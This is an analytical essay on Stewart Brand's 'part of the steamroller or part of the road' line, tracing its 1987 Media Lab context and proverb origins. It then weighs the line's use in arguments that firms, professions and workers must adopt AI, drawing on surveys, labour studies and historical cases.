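# Stewart Brand's "part of the steamroller or part of the road" line and its use in arguments about AI

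## What Brand wrote in 1987, and about whom

The steamroller line comes from Stewart Brand's *The Media Lab* (1987), a book about a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "Once a new technology rolls over you," Brand wrote, "if you're not part of the steamroller, you're part of the road." He was explaining why so many companies and agencies sponsored the laboratory, paying for an early look at its research. People now apply the line and similar phrases more broadly, to argue that a person or firm must take up artificial intelligence (AI) or be ruined by those who do, and that laboratories and countries must build advanced AI quickly because others will build it anyway.

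Brand made his name with the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which he started in 1968 as a guide to tools and books for people who wanted to live more independently. Fred Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, describes him as a go-between for the Californian communes that read the catalogue and the Californian engineers who were making computers interactive. By his own account, Brand was working on reflex by 1985, with "no idea whatever about futures". At forty-six he wrote to MIT to ask for a temporary job. He spent three months at the Media Lab from January 1986, helped on two of its projects and worked through seventy hours of interviews. Viking published his book on 15 September 1987.

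The laboratory was also new. Nicholas Negroponte, its founder and director, had spent seven years raising money for it with Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT. Negroponte held that the broadcasting, publishing and computing industries were about to merge, and that the best research lay where they overlapped. The Lab's eleven groups were working on personalised electronic newspapers, holograms, telephones that could hold a conversation, and a grade school full of computers. Its motto was "Demo or Die", a play on "publish or perish", which meant that researchers had to get their work running at least once in front of somebody. Brand used the phrase as the title of his first chapter, and the steamroller line appears in that chapter, on page 9.

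### Pages 8 and 9

Negroponte wanted viewers, listeners and readers to control what they saw, heard and read, so that everyone would become an editor. Brand calls this a populist programme and asks who supports it. He finds that politicians had paid no attention, but businesses were eager to sponsor the lab, including General Motors, the three big American television networks, IBM, Apple, Time Inc., Sony, LEGO, Kodak and Polaroid. The last two later went bankrupt. Brand puts the total at a hundred sponsors, a few of them government bodies. That figure looks high, since on page 167 he counts fourteen Japanese companies and gives their share as 18 percent, which implies a total of about 78. He writes that the corporate sponsors simply wanted to stay in business, and if their environment shifted they had to shift with it, "preferably just ahead of it".

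On the same page, Brand prints a graph from Marc Porat's 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis showing nearly half the American labour force already working with information. He says everyone in business has seen some version of it and heard the success stories. LEXIS was grossing $150 million a year by selling case law to lawyers electronically. Telerate was making the same amount from financial data, and its 39-year-old founder was worth $65 million. Apple had started in a garage, and Sony was "coining money" with compact disks.

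Brand then lists three failures. Knight-Ridder, a newspaper company, lost $50 million on videotex, an early way of sending pages of text to screens in people's homes, before it quit. Atari, which made electronic games, collapsed when its "E.T." game flopped. A single marketing mistake ruined Osborne Computer. These cases fit badly with the line that follows them, which doesn't account for companies that took up a new technology and failed anyway. Atari and Osborne made the technology, and Knight-Ridder had put $50 million into it.

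The line comes next, in its own paragraph. Brand then lists the questions of a worried executive, who wonders how a corporation can get to the front of this "without spending a hell of a lot of money", how to look ten years along a trend that might "devour or starve your present cash cows", and how to explore the fields where new businesses are starting without becoming one of the failures. In Brand's account, the executive reads in the newspaper that Massachusetts is booming, with unemployment down to 3.6 percent, and that MIT gets the credit. Then Negroponte gives a keynote speech with videos of his researchers working at the edge of what is possible, "and you buy in".

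The "you" in the passage is a corporation, since a private person has no cash cows and does not sponsor laboratories. The technology is electronic media, and the decision at the end is whether to pay for a subscription. Negroponte thought anything under $200,000 was hardly worth his time.

Later in the book Brand describes what sponsors got for their money, and the terms were milder than the steamroller line suggests. Sponsors had free access to the building, and the Lab kept nothing secret from any of them. When a company asked for exclusive rights, Negroponte offered it two options, each for $300,000 a year. It could have a private project but see none of the Lab's other work, or it could see the whole $6 million programme if it let everyone else see its project. Negroponte told Brand that every company so far had said it preferred the second option.

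The sponsors whom Brand quotes sound more curious than frightened. Nat Rochester of IBM said that his company got "rather ingrown" and that antitrust law and its own security rules made it hard to talk to outsiders. Jerome Rubin of Times Mirror, a publishing company, said that visits sparked ideas among his own people. A liaison officer from another firm reckoned that paying $100,000 for access to all the Lab's blue-sky thinkers was probably cheaper than employing one. Brand suspected that some companies took "a little Media Lab now and then as a vaccine", enough contact with new ideas to stay immune to them. He did not altogether disapprove, because a company does not want to adopt every new technology. On this view, companies need skill in choosing which technologies to adopt, a choice the steamroller line leaves out.

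### Whose opinion the line is

Brand arguably meant the line as his own view. He doesn't put it in quotation marks or attribute it to a speaker, and near the end of the book he writes a very similar line, again in his own voice: "Technology marches on, over you or through you, take your pick." He was not a detached observer, either. Turner says he was a key spokesman for the computer industry by the early 1980s. Negroponte helped with the book from proposal to final draft, and Brand consulted for the planning group of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell while writing it.

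The sentences around the line suggest the opposite. They report what everyone in business has seen and heard, and after the line they shift unannounced into an executive's thoughts. Brand has also been teasing business people for several pages. He calls them "business studs", a name from Tom Wolfe's 1966 article about the executives who flocked to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and he describes Negroponte's audience shivering "deliciously" at the thought that its industries may disappear. The last word before the purchase is "hypnotic", which would be an odd word for a decision he was recommending.

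Brand was probably both voicing the sponsors' fear and sharing the belief behind it, that the technology will arrive whatever anyone chooses. Page 9 contains no argument for this inevitability premise. The steamroller line follows a graph and seven anecdotes, three of which are about companies that backed the winning technology and lost.

The grammar is also odd, because "once" puts the choice after the technology has already rolled over you, when it is too late to join. Brand presumably meant something like "when", and the phrase "just ahead of it" on the previous page gives the timing he had in mind. But taken literally, the line is no use as advice, because it only sorts winners from losers afterwards. It doesn't help a firm decide today whether a new machine is a steamroller or another videotex.

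Six pages further on, Brand writes, "Watch out for overinterpretation, especially by me." He has just explained "handwaving", the MIT word for the gestures speakers make when they move from what they can prove to speculation. He then quotes Russell Neuman, an MIT political scientist who studied audiences for the Lab's television project and liked the Lab but distrusted the excitement around it. Neuman said there was a natural instinct to find "either a revolution or a conspiracy" in every new technology, and complained of popular futurists who sold books by waving their arms about exploding "information bombs". He told Brand that he might have to decide "how breathless to get in the first chapter", and Brand included the remark in that chapter, a few pages after the steamroller line.

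### The last chapter

Brand echoes the line in the closing chapter, "Quality of Life", with the phrase "over you or through you", and then turns to who controls the technology. The Lab, he writes, wants to make the individual "the driver of new information technology rather than the driven". The original line on page 9 mentions no driver, but here Brand treats control as a design problem. Computers should adapt to their users and respond at once, so that a person can converse with them. Messages and broadcasts should wait until the person wants them, so that "Prime time becomes my time."

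Brand says that neither personal renaissance nor "computerized personal hell" is guaranteed. He bet against Neuman's prediction that only a tenth of people would use home entertainment equipment interactively, and that they would do so only a tenth of the time.

More surprisingly, Brand writes after page 9 that people forget "there is no special hurry" about new communications technology. He considers these inventions mostly luxuries and says the world is not in danger for lack of them. If they are so wonderful, he thinks, they are worth bringing in "lovingly, adaptively, gradually", and growing too fast could provoke massive resistance or simply end in a crash. He considers peasant and tribal communities that have never used a telephone sound, and expects them to pick up the pieces "if the world city goes smash". He hopes that some city people will tune out too, write with a pen, and spend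 the time and money they save as they please. The steamroller line implies that all these people are part of the road, but Brand sees them as a reserve, and he begins the passage by warning against keeping all one's eggs in one basket.

The chapter also describes a race among large investors, who had begun in the 1980s to let computers trade on fixed formulas. Brand observes that anybody big in the financial markets now needed "robot investors" to keep up with everybody else's. He asks whether to debug them, to set a bigger computer over them as a traffic cop, or to "enforce a slower pace so humans are still in the loop". He leaves the question open and does not conclude that everyone should build faster robots. He adds that global weaponry has had similar problems.

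The book's final pages describe a laboratory the size of the world, in which people will be either the experimenters or the "experimentees". Brand writes that settling the matter will take a long political, economic and technological process, "but we can decide now which way we want it to go". He is asking readers to do more than pick a side, but he does not argue for stopping any technology. The only country he mentions as resisting one is the Soviet Union, which was still fighting the personal computer, and he does not hold it up as a model. His remedy for a bad set of technological futures is to "invent better ones". He treats the arrival of new technologies as more or less settled, but their design, pace and control as still open.

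### The older saying

Readers in 1987 would have recognised the line's structure from "If you're not part of the solution, you're part of the problem." Garson O'Toole (2023), in *Adage Origin*, traced that saying to Harry Emerson Fosdick, pastor of Riverside Church in New York. A Canadian newspaper of 27 October 1936 reported Fosdick's advice, given in a sermon, to consider whether each individual is "a part of the problem or a part of the answer". O'Toole soon added a notice of the sermon from 16 October and a listing for a radio broadcast of it that November. In recent decades people have more often credited Eldridge Cleaver, the Black Panther leader, who used a version in a 1968 speech.

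There is less evidence about the origin of the steamroller line. *The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* (2012), which Charles Clay Doyle, Wolfgang Mieder and Fred Shapiro compiled for Yale University Press, gives page 9 of Brand's book as its earliest citation. The editors add that the line "perhaps originated as an anti-proverb", a deliberate twist on a familiar saying, in this case the one about the solution and the problem. No steamroller version from before 1987 has come to light, so Brand is the first known user, but he may not have invented it. Earlier citations can still turn up. The same dictionary dates the solution-and-problem saying from 1937, and O'Toole found a use some months earlier. The steamroller line could also have circulated in offices and at conferences for years before anyone printed it. One sign that Brand may have coined it is that he credits other phrases he borrows,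 such as the poet Gary Snyder's "sea of information", but credits nobody for this one.

Brand's twist turns a call to help with a shared problem into a warning to look after yourself. Fosdick's bystander does harm by standing by, but can stop; in 1941 Fosdick wrote of people moving, one by one, from the problem to the solution. In Brand's version, the steamroller flattens bystanders who do no harm. His line also leaves out the question of whether the steamroller should be on that street at all.

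The next citation in the *Dictionary of Modern Proverbs* is from James Jorgensen's *It's Never Too Late to Get Rich* (1994). Jorgensen quotes a letter from someone who thinks it is worth understanding individual retirement accounts, because "if you're not part of the steamroller you're part of the asphalt". The "you" was General Motors in 1987, but here it is a person with a pension to manage, and the sentence no longer mentions new technology.

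## How the line and its relatives are used about AI

Quotation pages print the line without its context. The web page *New Technology*, for example, gives Brand's name but no book, date or page. Its readers can't tell that Brand was writing about a laboratory's corporate sponsors, so they could take the sentence to be about any technology and "you" to mean anyone.

There is little sign that prominent people in AI use Brand's line. No major speech, official report or research paper about AI is known to quote it, and no dated use about the internet by a named speaker has turned up either. It may be more common than it looks, because people use such lines in talks and slides that nobody transcribes, but it is not a stock slogan of the AI debate. Several similar remarks circulate with a named speaker and a date. They differ mainly in whether "you" means a firm, a profession, or a laboratory or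 country, and nothing suggests that the speakers had Brand in mind.

### Firms

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, came closest to Brand's image in April 2024, on *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC. The host, Harry Stebbings, said he wasn't investing in companies that build applications on top of AI models, because OpenAI kept releasing products that killed them.

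Altman answered that startups had two strategies. They could assume that the models would not get better and build "little things on top", or assume that the models would keep improving at the same pace and build for that. He thought 95 percent of the world should bet on the second, but many startups had chosen the first. He said that when OpenAI did its "fundamental job" of improving the model, "we're going to steamroll you", and that it would do so because it had a mission, not out of dislike.

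The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* reports Altman's example that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, it would probably overtake any product that relied solely on GPT-4. Altman immediately added that a "giant set of startups" would benefit from a much better model. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Stebbings that one way to tell the two groups apart was to ask a company whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite it. He said some companies kept asking OpenAI when the next model was coming, while others never did.

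Altman's "we" makes OpenAI the driver of the steamroller. He also gives founders the choice before it arrives, while they can still act on it. But unlike Brand, he doesn't promise that taking part will save you. The startups he expected to flatten were already building on OpenAI's models. The winners he described weren't part of the steamroller, because they didn't own the models. They sold something that better models would make more valuable. His advice also suited OpenAI, which earns money from startups that build on its models and want the next one.

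Others soon dropped Altman's qualifications. 20VC's producers opened the episode with a clip that stops at "steamroll you", before Altman mentions the startups that would benefit. Four months later Eric Olson (2024), chief executive of Consensus, a search engine for peer-reviewed research, wrote in *Fortune* that Altman had threatened any startup in or around OpenAI's "blast radius". Olson's article, *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups*, explained why he wasn't worried.

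Olson conceded that OpenAI would flatten some "thin wrappers", products that add little technology of their own to someone else's model. Jasper, a copywriting tool that ran on OpenAI's models, was valued at a billion dollars before ChatGPT offered users much the same thing directly. Jasper's revenue then fell sharply. But Olson argued that most companies start as thin wrappers and have to build more of their own. By the same standard, he wrote, Delta is a thin wrapper over Boeing's planes. He also thought that AI had made it easy to copy the look of a great product without making it easier to build one. His example was Perplexity, an AI search startup that users preferred to Google's AI summaries. In his view, large companies also neglect narrow problems. Google Scholar was the most used academic search tool but was widely disliked, because it was a "side quest" for Google.

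Olson picked companies that were doing well in 2024, and he had his own company to defend, since OpenAI had announced it was moving into search. He and Altman disagree less than his headline implies. Olson writes that when the technology underneath improves, "so does your product", which is Altman's second strategy. Olson also expects some "startup roadkill". They differ over what protects a firm. Altman and Lightcap look for a product that gains from a better model, while Olson thinks design, specialisation and customers' trust can protect a firm even when OpenAI offers the same basic function.

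Altman sounded much calmer about everybody else. He told Stebbings that "societal inertia is just a big deal" and that people take a while to adopt even amazing technology. Lightcap said that large companies moved more slowly than software developers, and complained that they wanted a measurable saving, such as 20 percent off one part of a supply chain. He wanted them to give their staff access to the tools and accept that the gains would be hard to measure. This is the advice of someone selling the tools, but he did not warn that slow companies would be steamrolled.

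### Professions

Radiologists have a saying that started as reassurance. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that within five years AI would obviously do better than radiologists. He compared them to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Christine Book (2024) that he tweeted his reply in 2017. That November he gave it in person at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, he asked his audience how many would fly in an aeroplane without a human pilot, and predicted that AI would become their autopilot. He said AI would not replace them, but "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't".

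*Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019), an editorial, ends with the same words. Langlotz spends most of it defending the first half of the saying, that the profession will survive. He wrote that researchers had tested AI on one or a few diseases, while a catalogue of radiology diagnoses had nearly 20,000 terms. He also noted that the number of bank tellers in the United States rose from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000.

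Neither point shows that users of AI will replace non-users, and the only relevant episode in the editorial is evidence against it. After Congress provided extra payment for using computers to help detect breast cancer on mammograms, American radiologists "flocked" to buy the systems. Later studies suggested that the systems had no appreciable effect on accuracy. Radiologists who didn't buy them would have missed the extra payment, but apparently read mammograms about as well as those who did. Langlotz, who disclosed stock options from four companies that he advised or consulted for, told the story as a warning about hype.

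In Langlotz's saying, the threat is a colleague who uses AI rather than Brand's steamroller. That is less frightening, because a radiologist can learn to use AI and doesn't have to outperform it. The saying also depends on a radiologist with AI doing better than AI alone. Tal Behar, of a medical conference, later asked Langlotz whether he still believed it. In *Curtis P. Langlotz’s responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*, he said yes, because human and machine intelligence complement each other. He acknowledged recent studies in which AI alone beat a physician working with AI, and blamed these results largely on poor collaboration between the two.

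In the same answer he predicted that "no radiologist will be displaced". He expected AI to reduce the need for radiologists, but the number of scans to grow faster, and radiologists to welcome the help. If he is right, the users of AI will have nobody to replace. The saying makes more sense as encouragement than as a forecast, especially in a profession that is short of people, as Langlotz told Book.

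Others extended Langlotz's claim as it spread. *Human, All Too Human?*, a review of AI in medical imaging, applies it to all of healthcare. According to the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*, S. Liu of the Chinese Society of Radiology said that it was becoming reality in China, and that those who embraced change would "own the future". Liu's evidence was that more radiologists were using AI each year, which shows adoption but not replacement. The European Society of Radiology went further in its white paper *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence*, calling opposition to AI "a futile effort" and the change in radiologists' work "inevitable". Langlotz's wording doesn't depend on the change being inevitable. The society also saw a danger that awestruck people would simply follow computers' instructions.

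In January 2026, von Tresckow, Schregel and colleagues still cited Langlotz in *Research Reality in Neuroradiology*, but they treated his answer as a question, writing that the critical issue was whether radiologists who use AI would replace those who do not. Their survey of researchers at German hospitals can't settle that, because it asked about AI in research, not about jobs. Of the 50 people who answered the question on AI, 29 used it at least occasionally, and only one neither used it nor was interested.

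Michalak, Dawes and Wallace make a milder version of the argument in *Envisioning AI's Role in Libraries*, published in May 2026 in *C&RL News*, a journal for academic librarians. They say the question is how to integrate AI ethically and equitably, not whether it belongs in libraries. They make no threat, but they still assume that AI is coming. They also accept that people should sometimes refuse it, since they want students to learn when to use AI "and when to resist it". Russell Michalak, a library director, describes a student who asked a chatbot to make an essay "more juicy". After the class compared the two versions, the student admitted that the new one no longer sounded like them.

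Ava Wallace, who is training as a librarian, raises a problem for every version that addresses workers. She hopes AI will clear cataloguing backlogs but fears that, at worst, it will also reduce entry-level jobs. A library could then follow the advice and do well, while a beginner who was willing to use AI found no job there. In 1987 "you" was a corporation, and Brand had no reason to separate its interests from those of its staff, but anyone who repeats the line to employees does have a reason to separate them.

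### Laboratories and countries

There is no known prominent use of the steamroller image to urge an AI laboratory or a government to build faster. People who make the race argument put it in other words. Altman did describe one appeal for speed, from a startup developing an AI medical adviser, but it was based on patients' needs rather than fear of rivals. On the morning of the podcast, the company had told him where OpenAI's model fell short and how many patients were dying every day he delayed. He called it "an effective pitch".

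A closer parallel is *Resisting technological inevitability*, a study of Google Wing's delivery drones. It discusses governments and communities that hear, and then repeat, stories that the arrival of new machines is unstoppable. It distinguishes these stories from technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust to it. Some determinists accept that social factors also affect technology and its consequences, but stories of inevitability leave no room for human influence. The study warns that these stories disempower the public bodies that believe them.

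A government has options that a corporation lacks. General Motors could decide whether to sponsor the Media Lab, but not whether to regulate electronic media. A government can license drones, restrict them or ban them from a neighbourhood. Officials who act as if they had only Brand's two options give up those powers.

### Brand on AI now

Brand, now 87, has given interviews through much of 2026 about his new book, *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One*. In February he told Steve Rose of *The Guardian* that psychedelic drugs had "levelled off", while computers had been "an exponential takeoff" (Rose, 2026, *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life*). Rose, rather than Brand, named AI as the latest stage of that takeoff. Brand thought the benefits of personal computers, smartphones and the internet had gone far beyond what people imagined, but added that an "absolutely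 unmitigated benefit is pretty rare".

He didn't warn Rose about being left behind. Talking about the future in general, he recommended watching for signs of the scenarios one likes and dislikes, and then to "lean differentially toward" the better ones. He said that many individuals and some institutions do this bit by bit, and that we "muddle our way forward". The headline attributes to him the statement that we don't need to "passively accept our fate", but in the article this is Rose's paraphrase. His advice is closer to the end of *The Media Lab*, where readers could still decide which way they wanted things to go, than to page 9.

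One example from the new book counts against the line. In the Vietnam War, American soldiers carried the M16, a more advanced rifle than the Viet Cong's AK-47, and lighter and more accurate. But the AK-47 was easier to fix and less likely to malfunction, and many Americans died when their M16s jammed because they were poorly maintained. On The Ezra Klein Show's *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle* (2026), Brand defined maintenance as "what keeps things going" and said people were beginning to see civilisation as something to maintain.

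The episode notes in Up@dawn 2.0's *Stewart Brand, Maintenance* (2026) list AI among the subjects of that conversation. *The Case for a Maintenance Mindset*, Todd Oppenheimer's interview with Brand while Brand was still drafting the book online, also has a section on AI. These interviews are the places to look for Brand's own words on AI.

Opus, one of Anthropic's AI models, wrote You On AI's *Stewart Brand — On AI* as a simulation of Brand's thinking, and the book opens with a note that he neither wrote nor endorsed it. A writer could easily quote it as Brand's own words by mistake. Its chapter titles include "The Maintenance Ethic" and "Access to Tools", which was the *Whole Earth Catalog*'s slogan. In the first chapter of You On AI's edition, Opus starts from a diagram that Brand published in 1999, with fast-changing layers such as fashion and commerce above slow ones such as culture and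 nature, and applies it to AI.

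## The argument that you must adopt AI or be flattened

Suppose, as the inevitability premise has it, that AI will spread through most kinds of work. It still doesn't follow that every firm and worker should take it up at once. Written out in full, the adoption argument runs:

1. AI will transform your field.
2. Either you join in or it crushes you.
3. Joining in protects you.
4. So you should join now.

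Brand's line is a version of the second premise. People who repeat it as advice must also assume the third premise, because there is no point in adopting AI to avoid being flattened if those who adopt it are flattened too.

### The case for joining

The best argument for adoption is about competition. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen describes a process that he thinks works on firms, institutions and technologies. Anyone who finds a way to produce more from the same investment gains an advantage over their competitors, whatever they are competing at. The better method spreads, and rivals who don't copy it eventually disappear.

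If two translation agencies each charge $100 for a job that costs them $90, and one cuts its cost to $60 by using AI, that agency can lower its price to $80 and still double its profit to $20 a job. If the other agency matches that price, it loses $10 on every job. It has to use AI too, find customers who will pay extra, or close. Its owner might dislike AI and think the new translations are worse, but that makes no difference if the customers don't mind.

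Heylighen adds the condition that other things are equal, and often they aren't. AI has to lower the cost of the whole job, including checking the output. Revolution Software, which makes the *Broken Sword* games, tried generative AI early in production and found that its artists and writers spent more time fixing the results than they had saved. Its head, Charles Cecil, called AI "an expensive mistake".

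Even where AI does cut costs, the two agencies can undercut each other once both use it, until the price is close to $60 and their customers have most of the saving. The second agency had to adopt AI to stay in business, but it ends up no safer than before. It also doesn't have to be the first to adopt. Heylighen describes evolution as trial and error, and the first firms to use a method are testing it. His argument is a better reason to copy what has worked for a competitor than to adopt AI before anybody knows what works.

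In *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) defend adopting AI with the example of the record producer Trevor Horn. In May 1982 the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesisers and drum machines, after Barry Manilow replaced the string section on his British tour with synthesiser players. Horn, who had sung "Video Killed the Radio Star" three years earlier, used such machines to produce Frankie Goes to Hollywood, ABC and Grace Jones. Woodbridge and O'Hare conclude that the people who absorb a new tool "define the next decade of the form", and that with AI the time to get ahead is now. TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026) draws the same parallel with AI music. The union never adopted the branch's motion as national policy, so neither account should make it sound united.

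Horn's career shows that a person can do very well by adopting early. But he was a producer, who chose the machines and the players, and the musicians at risk were the ones he no longer needed to hire. Woodbridge and O'Hare acknowledge that some session players retrained as programmers and prospered, while others did not. They don't say how many were in each group, or how many producers bought the same equipment and had no hits. They also believe that the people who gain from a new tool are usually not the people it displaces. If they are right, synthesisers were good for pop music, but telling a violinist in 1982 to buy one may have been poor advice.

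### The positions between steamroller and road

The premise that you must join or be crushed is a false dichotomy, because one can also adopt late. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), only 18 percent of American firms used AI in any part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, and 22 percent expected to within six months. The share using AI rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms were more likely to use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 69 percent, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The two surveys sampled different firms and asked different questions. On the lower figure, most American firms were still in business without AI three years after ChatGPT came out.

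Late adopters can also do excellent work. Avid's editing software went on sale in 1989 and began to replace the machines on which editors cut physical film. Walter Murch, who had edited *Apocalypse Now* on those machines, used Avid on *The English Patient* (1996) and won Oscars for both its editing and its sound.

Most adopters are selective, too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was an hour and a half a week.

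Andrea Baer, who teaches research skills to students, defends selective use and outright refusal on principle. In *Investigating the “Feeling Rules” of Generative AI and Imagining Alternative Futures* (Baer, 2025), she writes that librarians keep hearing that they must embrace AI, "and quickly, before we fall behind". "Feeling rules" is the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for social expectations about which emotions people should have and show. Under the rules Baer describes, enthusiasm is considered professional, while doubt is considered a kind of anxiety that librarians should cure by using the tools. This helps to explain why the false dichotomy persists, since colleagues treat a librarian's objection to even one use of AI as a sign of anxiety.

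Baer accepts some narrow uses of AI, such as in medical diagnosis. She objects to the rest largely because of exploited labour, environmental damage and what students fail to learn when they use chatbots instead of thinking for themselves. She says that her students who avoid chatbots learn far more and are better prepared for work, but those students may have been keener to begin with. She shows that refusing AI can be a reasoned position, but not that it is safe for somebody's job.

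Some companies treat not using AI as a selling point. Games Workshop has ruled out generative AI for *Warhammer 40,000*, and Jagex says it will never use it to make content for its game *RuneScape*. Woodbridge and O'Hare see these as commercial decisions by companies whose customers want to know that people made the work. They also report that fully AI-generated tracks made up 44 percent of new uploads to the streaming service Deezer in April 2026, but only 1 to 3 percent of plays. That comparison somewhat overstates human musicians' advantage, since most new tracks by unknown people also get few plays.

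Unions can bargain over the terms on which a machine is introduced. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, under James Petrillo, stopped making records. The strike lasted 27 months and ended with the record companies agreeing to pay a royalty on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. After Congress outlawed that arrangement, the union struck again in 1948 and won a jointly run fund to pay for free live performances, which still spends several million dollars a year. Recording continued, but on terms the musicians had helped set. Woodbridge and O'Hare compare this with the 1982 vote against synthesisers and conclude that charging for a machine works better than banning it. The comparison is a little unfair to bans, because the 1982 motion never became union policy and so is a poor test of one.

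Governments can change the terms for everybody. The bandleader John Philip Sousa attacked the phonograph in a 1906 essay, "The Menace of Mechanical Music", partly to lobby for a new copyright law. The Copyright Act of 1909 allowed companies to record a composer's music but made them pay for a licence. Sousa, who had helped to change the law, made good money from the recordings that followed. Brand's line leaves out people like him, who oppose a technology and later benefit from it under new rules they helped to bring about.

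A defender of the line can reply that some of these positions are open only for a while. Portrait miniaturists also sold handmade likenesses, and photography wiped out their trade within a working generation after 1839. Petrillo's strikes worked because nobody could make new records without musicians. A recording strike costs a company much less if it can generate songs that people will pay for. A late adopter may be unable to catch up with more skilled competitors.

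This is a serious reply, but it doesn't show that people must either join or be crushed. If a union will lose its bargaining power, its members should bargain now, while employers still need them. Someone who spends those years only learning the tools may miss the chance. The reply also applies equally to adoption, because an early adopter's advantage lasts only until everyone else has the same software.

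### What happened to the sponsors

Brand's own book offers a rough test of whether joining protects you. Few companies in 1987 had a better view of the coming technology than the Media Lab's sponsors. Of those sponsors, IBM, Apple, Sony and LEGO still exist. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001 and Kodak in 2012. The personal computer maker Compaq bought Digital Equipment in 1998. Digital Equipment made computers itself, so a lack of interest in them can't explain its failure.

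People usually tell the story of Kodak's failure as a warning to adopt new technology sooner. In Woodbridge and O'Hare's version, a Kodak engineer named Steven Sasson built the first digital camera in 1975, which was the size of a toaster and took 23 seconds to save a picture. Executives were curious but worried about the film business, and Kodak held the project back while its competitors built the market. The company had about 145,000 employees at its peak in the early 1980s and about 19,000 when it went bankrupt. Woodbridge and O'Hare conclude that digital cameras were going to replace film anyway, "so you may as well be the company that does".

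But Kodak did eventually adopt digital photography, and by 2005 it was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Customers who used film had to keep buying it, though, while those with a digital camera paid once. Polaroid, which depended on sales of instant film, had the same problem, and it had also brought out digital cameras before it failed. After smartphones arrived, the market for compact cameras collapsed. Woodbridge and O'Hare themselves report a page later that manufacturers shipped 108.8 million in 2010 and 3.01 million in 2021. If Kodak had moved faster, it might have made more money for some years, but it would still have been leading a market that was about to shrink by 97 percent. It needed a business that could make money after film, and adopting digital cameras didn't give it one.

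The sponsors are only a rough test, though. A company can pay a laboratory without adopting what it invents, and Brand himself suspected that some companies visited as a kind of vaccination. Seven well-known names out of perhaps a hundred can't give a failure rate, and without a matching group of companies that stayed away, nobody can tell whether sponsorship helped. The cases do show that a company can see a technology coming, pay to study it, even sell it, and still fail. They also include LEGO, which survived while still selling mainly plastic bricks.

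### Adopters compared with everyone else

Researchers can now compare people who adopted AI with people who didn't, a comparison that is missing for the sponsors. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared before and after ChatGPT's release.

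After allowing for earlier differences in pay, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot adoption on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Adopters whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users whose employers did not, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Daily users and people who said they saved over an hour a day had gained no more than other adopters.

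Adopters were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings. That may be a benefit of adopting AI, although people often change jobs because they have found better pay. For most workers, the study counts equally against the claims that joining protects you and that abstainers get crushed. The survey covered only workers who still had jobs in these occupations in June 2024, so it could have missed people whom AI had already pushed out. To look for them, Humlum and Vestergaard also tracked everyone who had been at those workplaces before ChatGPT. Those at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not lost hours compared with the others.

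Young Americans have fared worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could do the work. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

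These figures support the premise that AI will transform some fields, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call them descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for differences in education, and is smaller in national surveys. But it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

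Their findings on hiring are a problem for the adoption argument. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Ava Wallace raised this problem about libraries, where a beginner may be willing to use AI and still find no job. The payroll records don't show which applicants knew the tools, so they can't be used to test whether that knowledge helped. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in several Danish occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They estimate that adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the fall. Firms may have cut hiring for other reasons, or because they expected AI to do the work later.

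For firms, the evidence in favour of joining is better. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched 21,559 American firms' payments to AI companies with records of their staff. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month for three months in a row. Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent most per employee had about 10 percent more staff than similar firms that adopted later, and 12 percent more in entry-level jobs. The other two thirds showed no detectable change. The heavy spenders' lead grew over time, which supports the defender's point that waiting can put a firm at a disadvantage.

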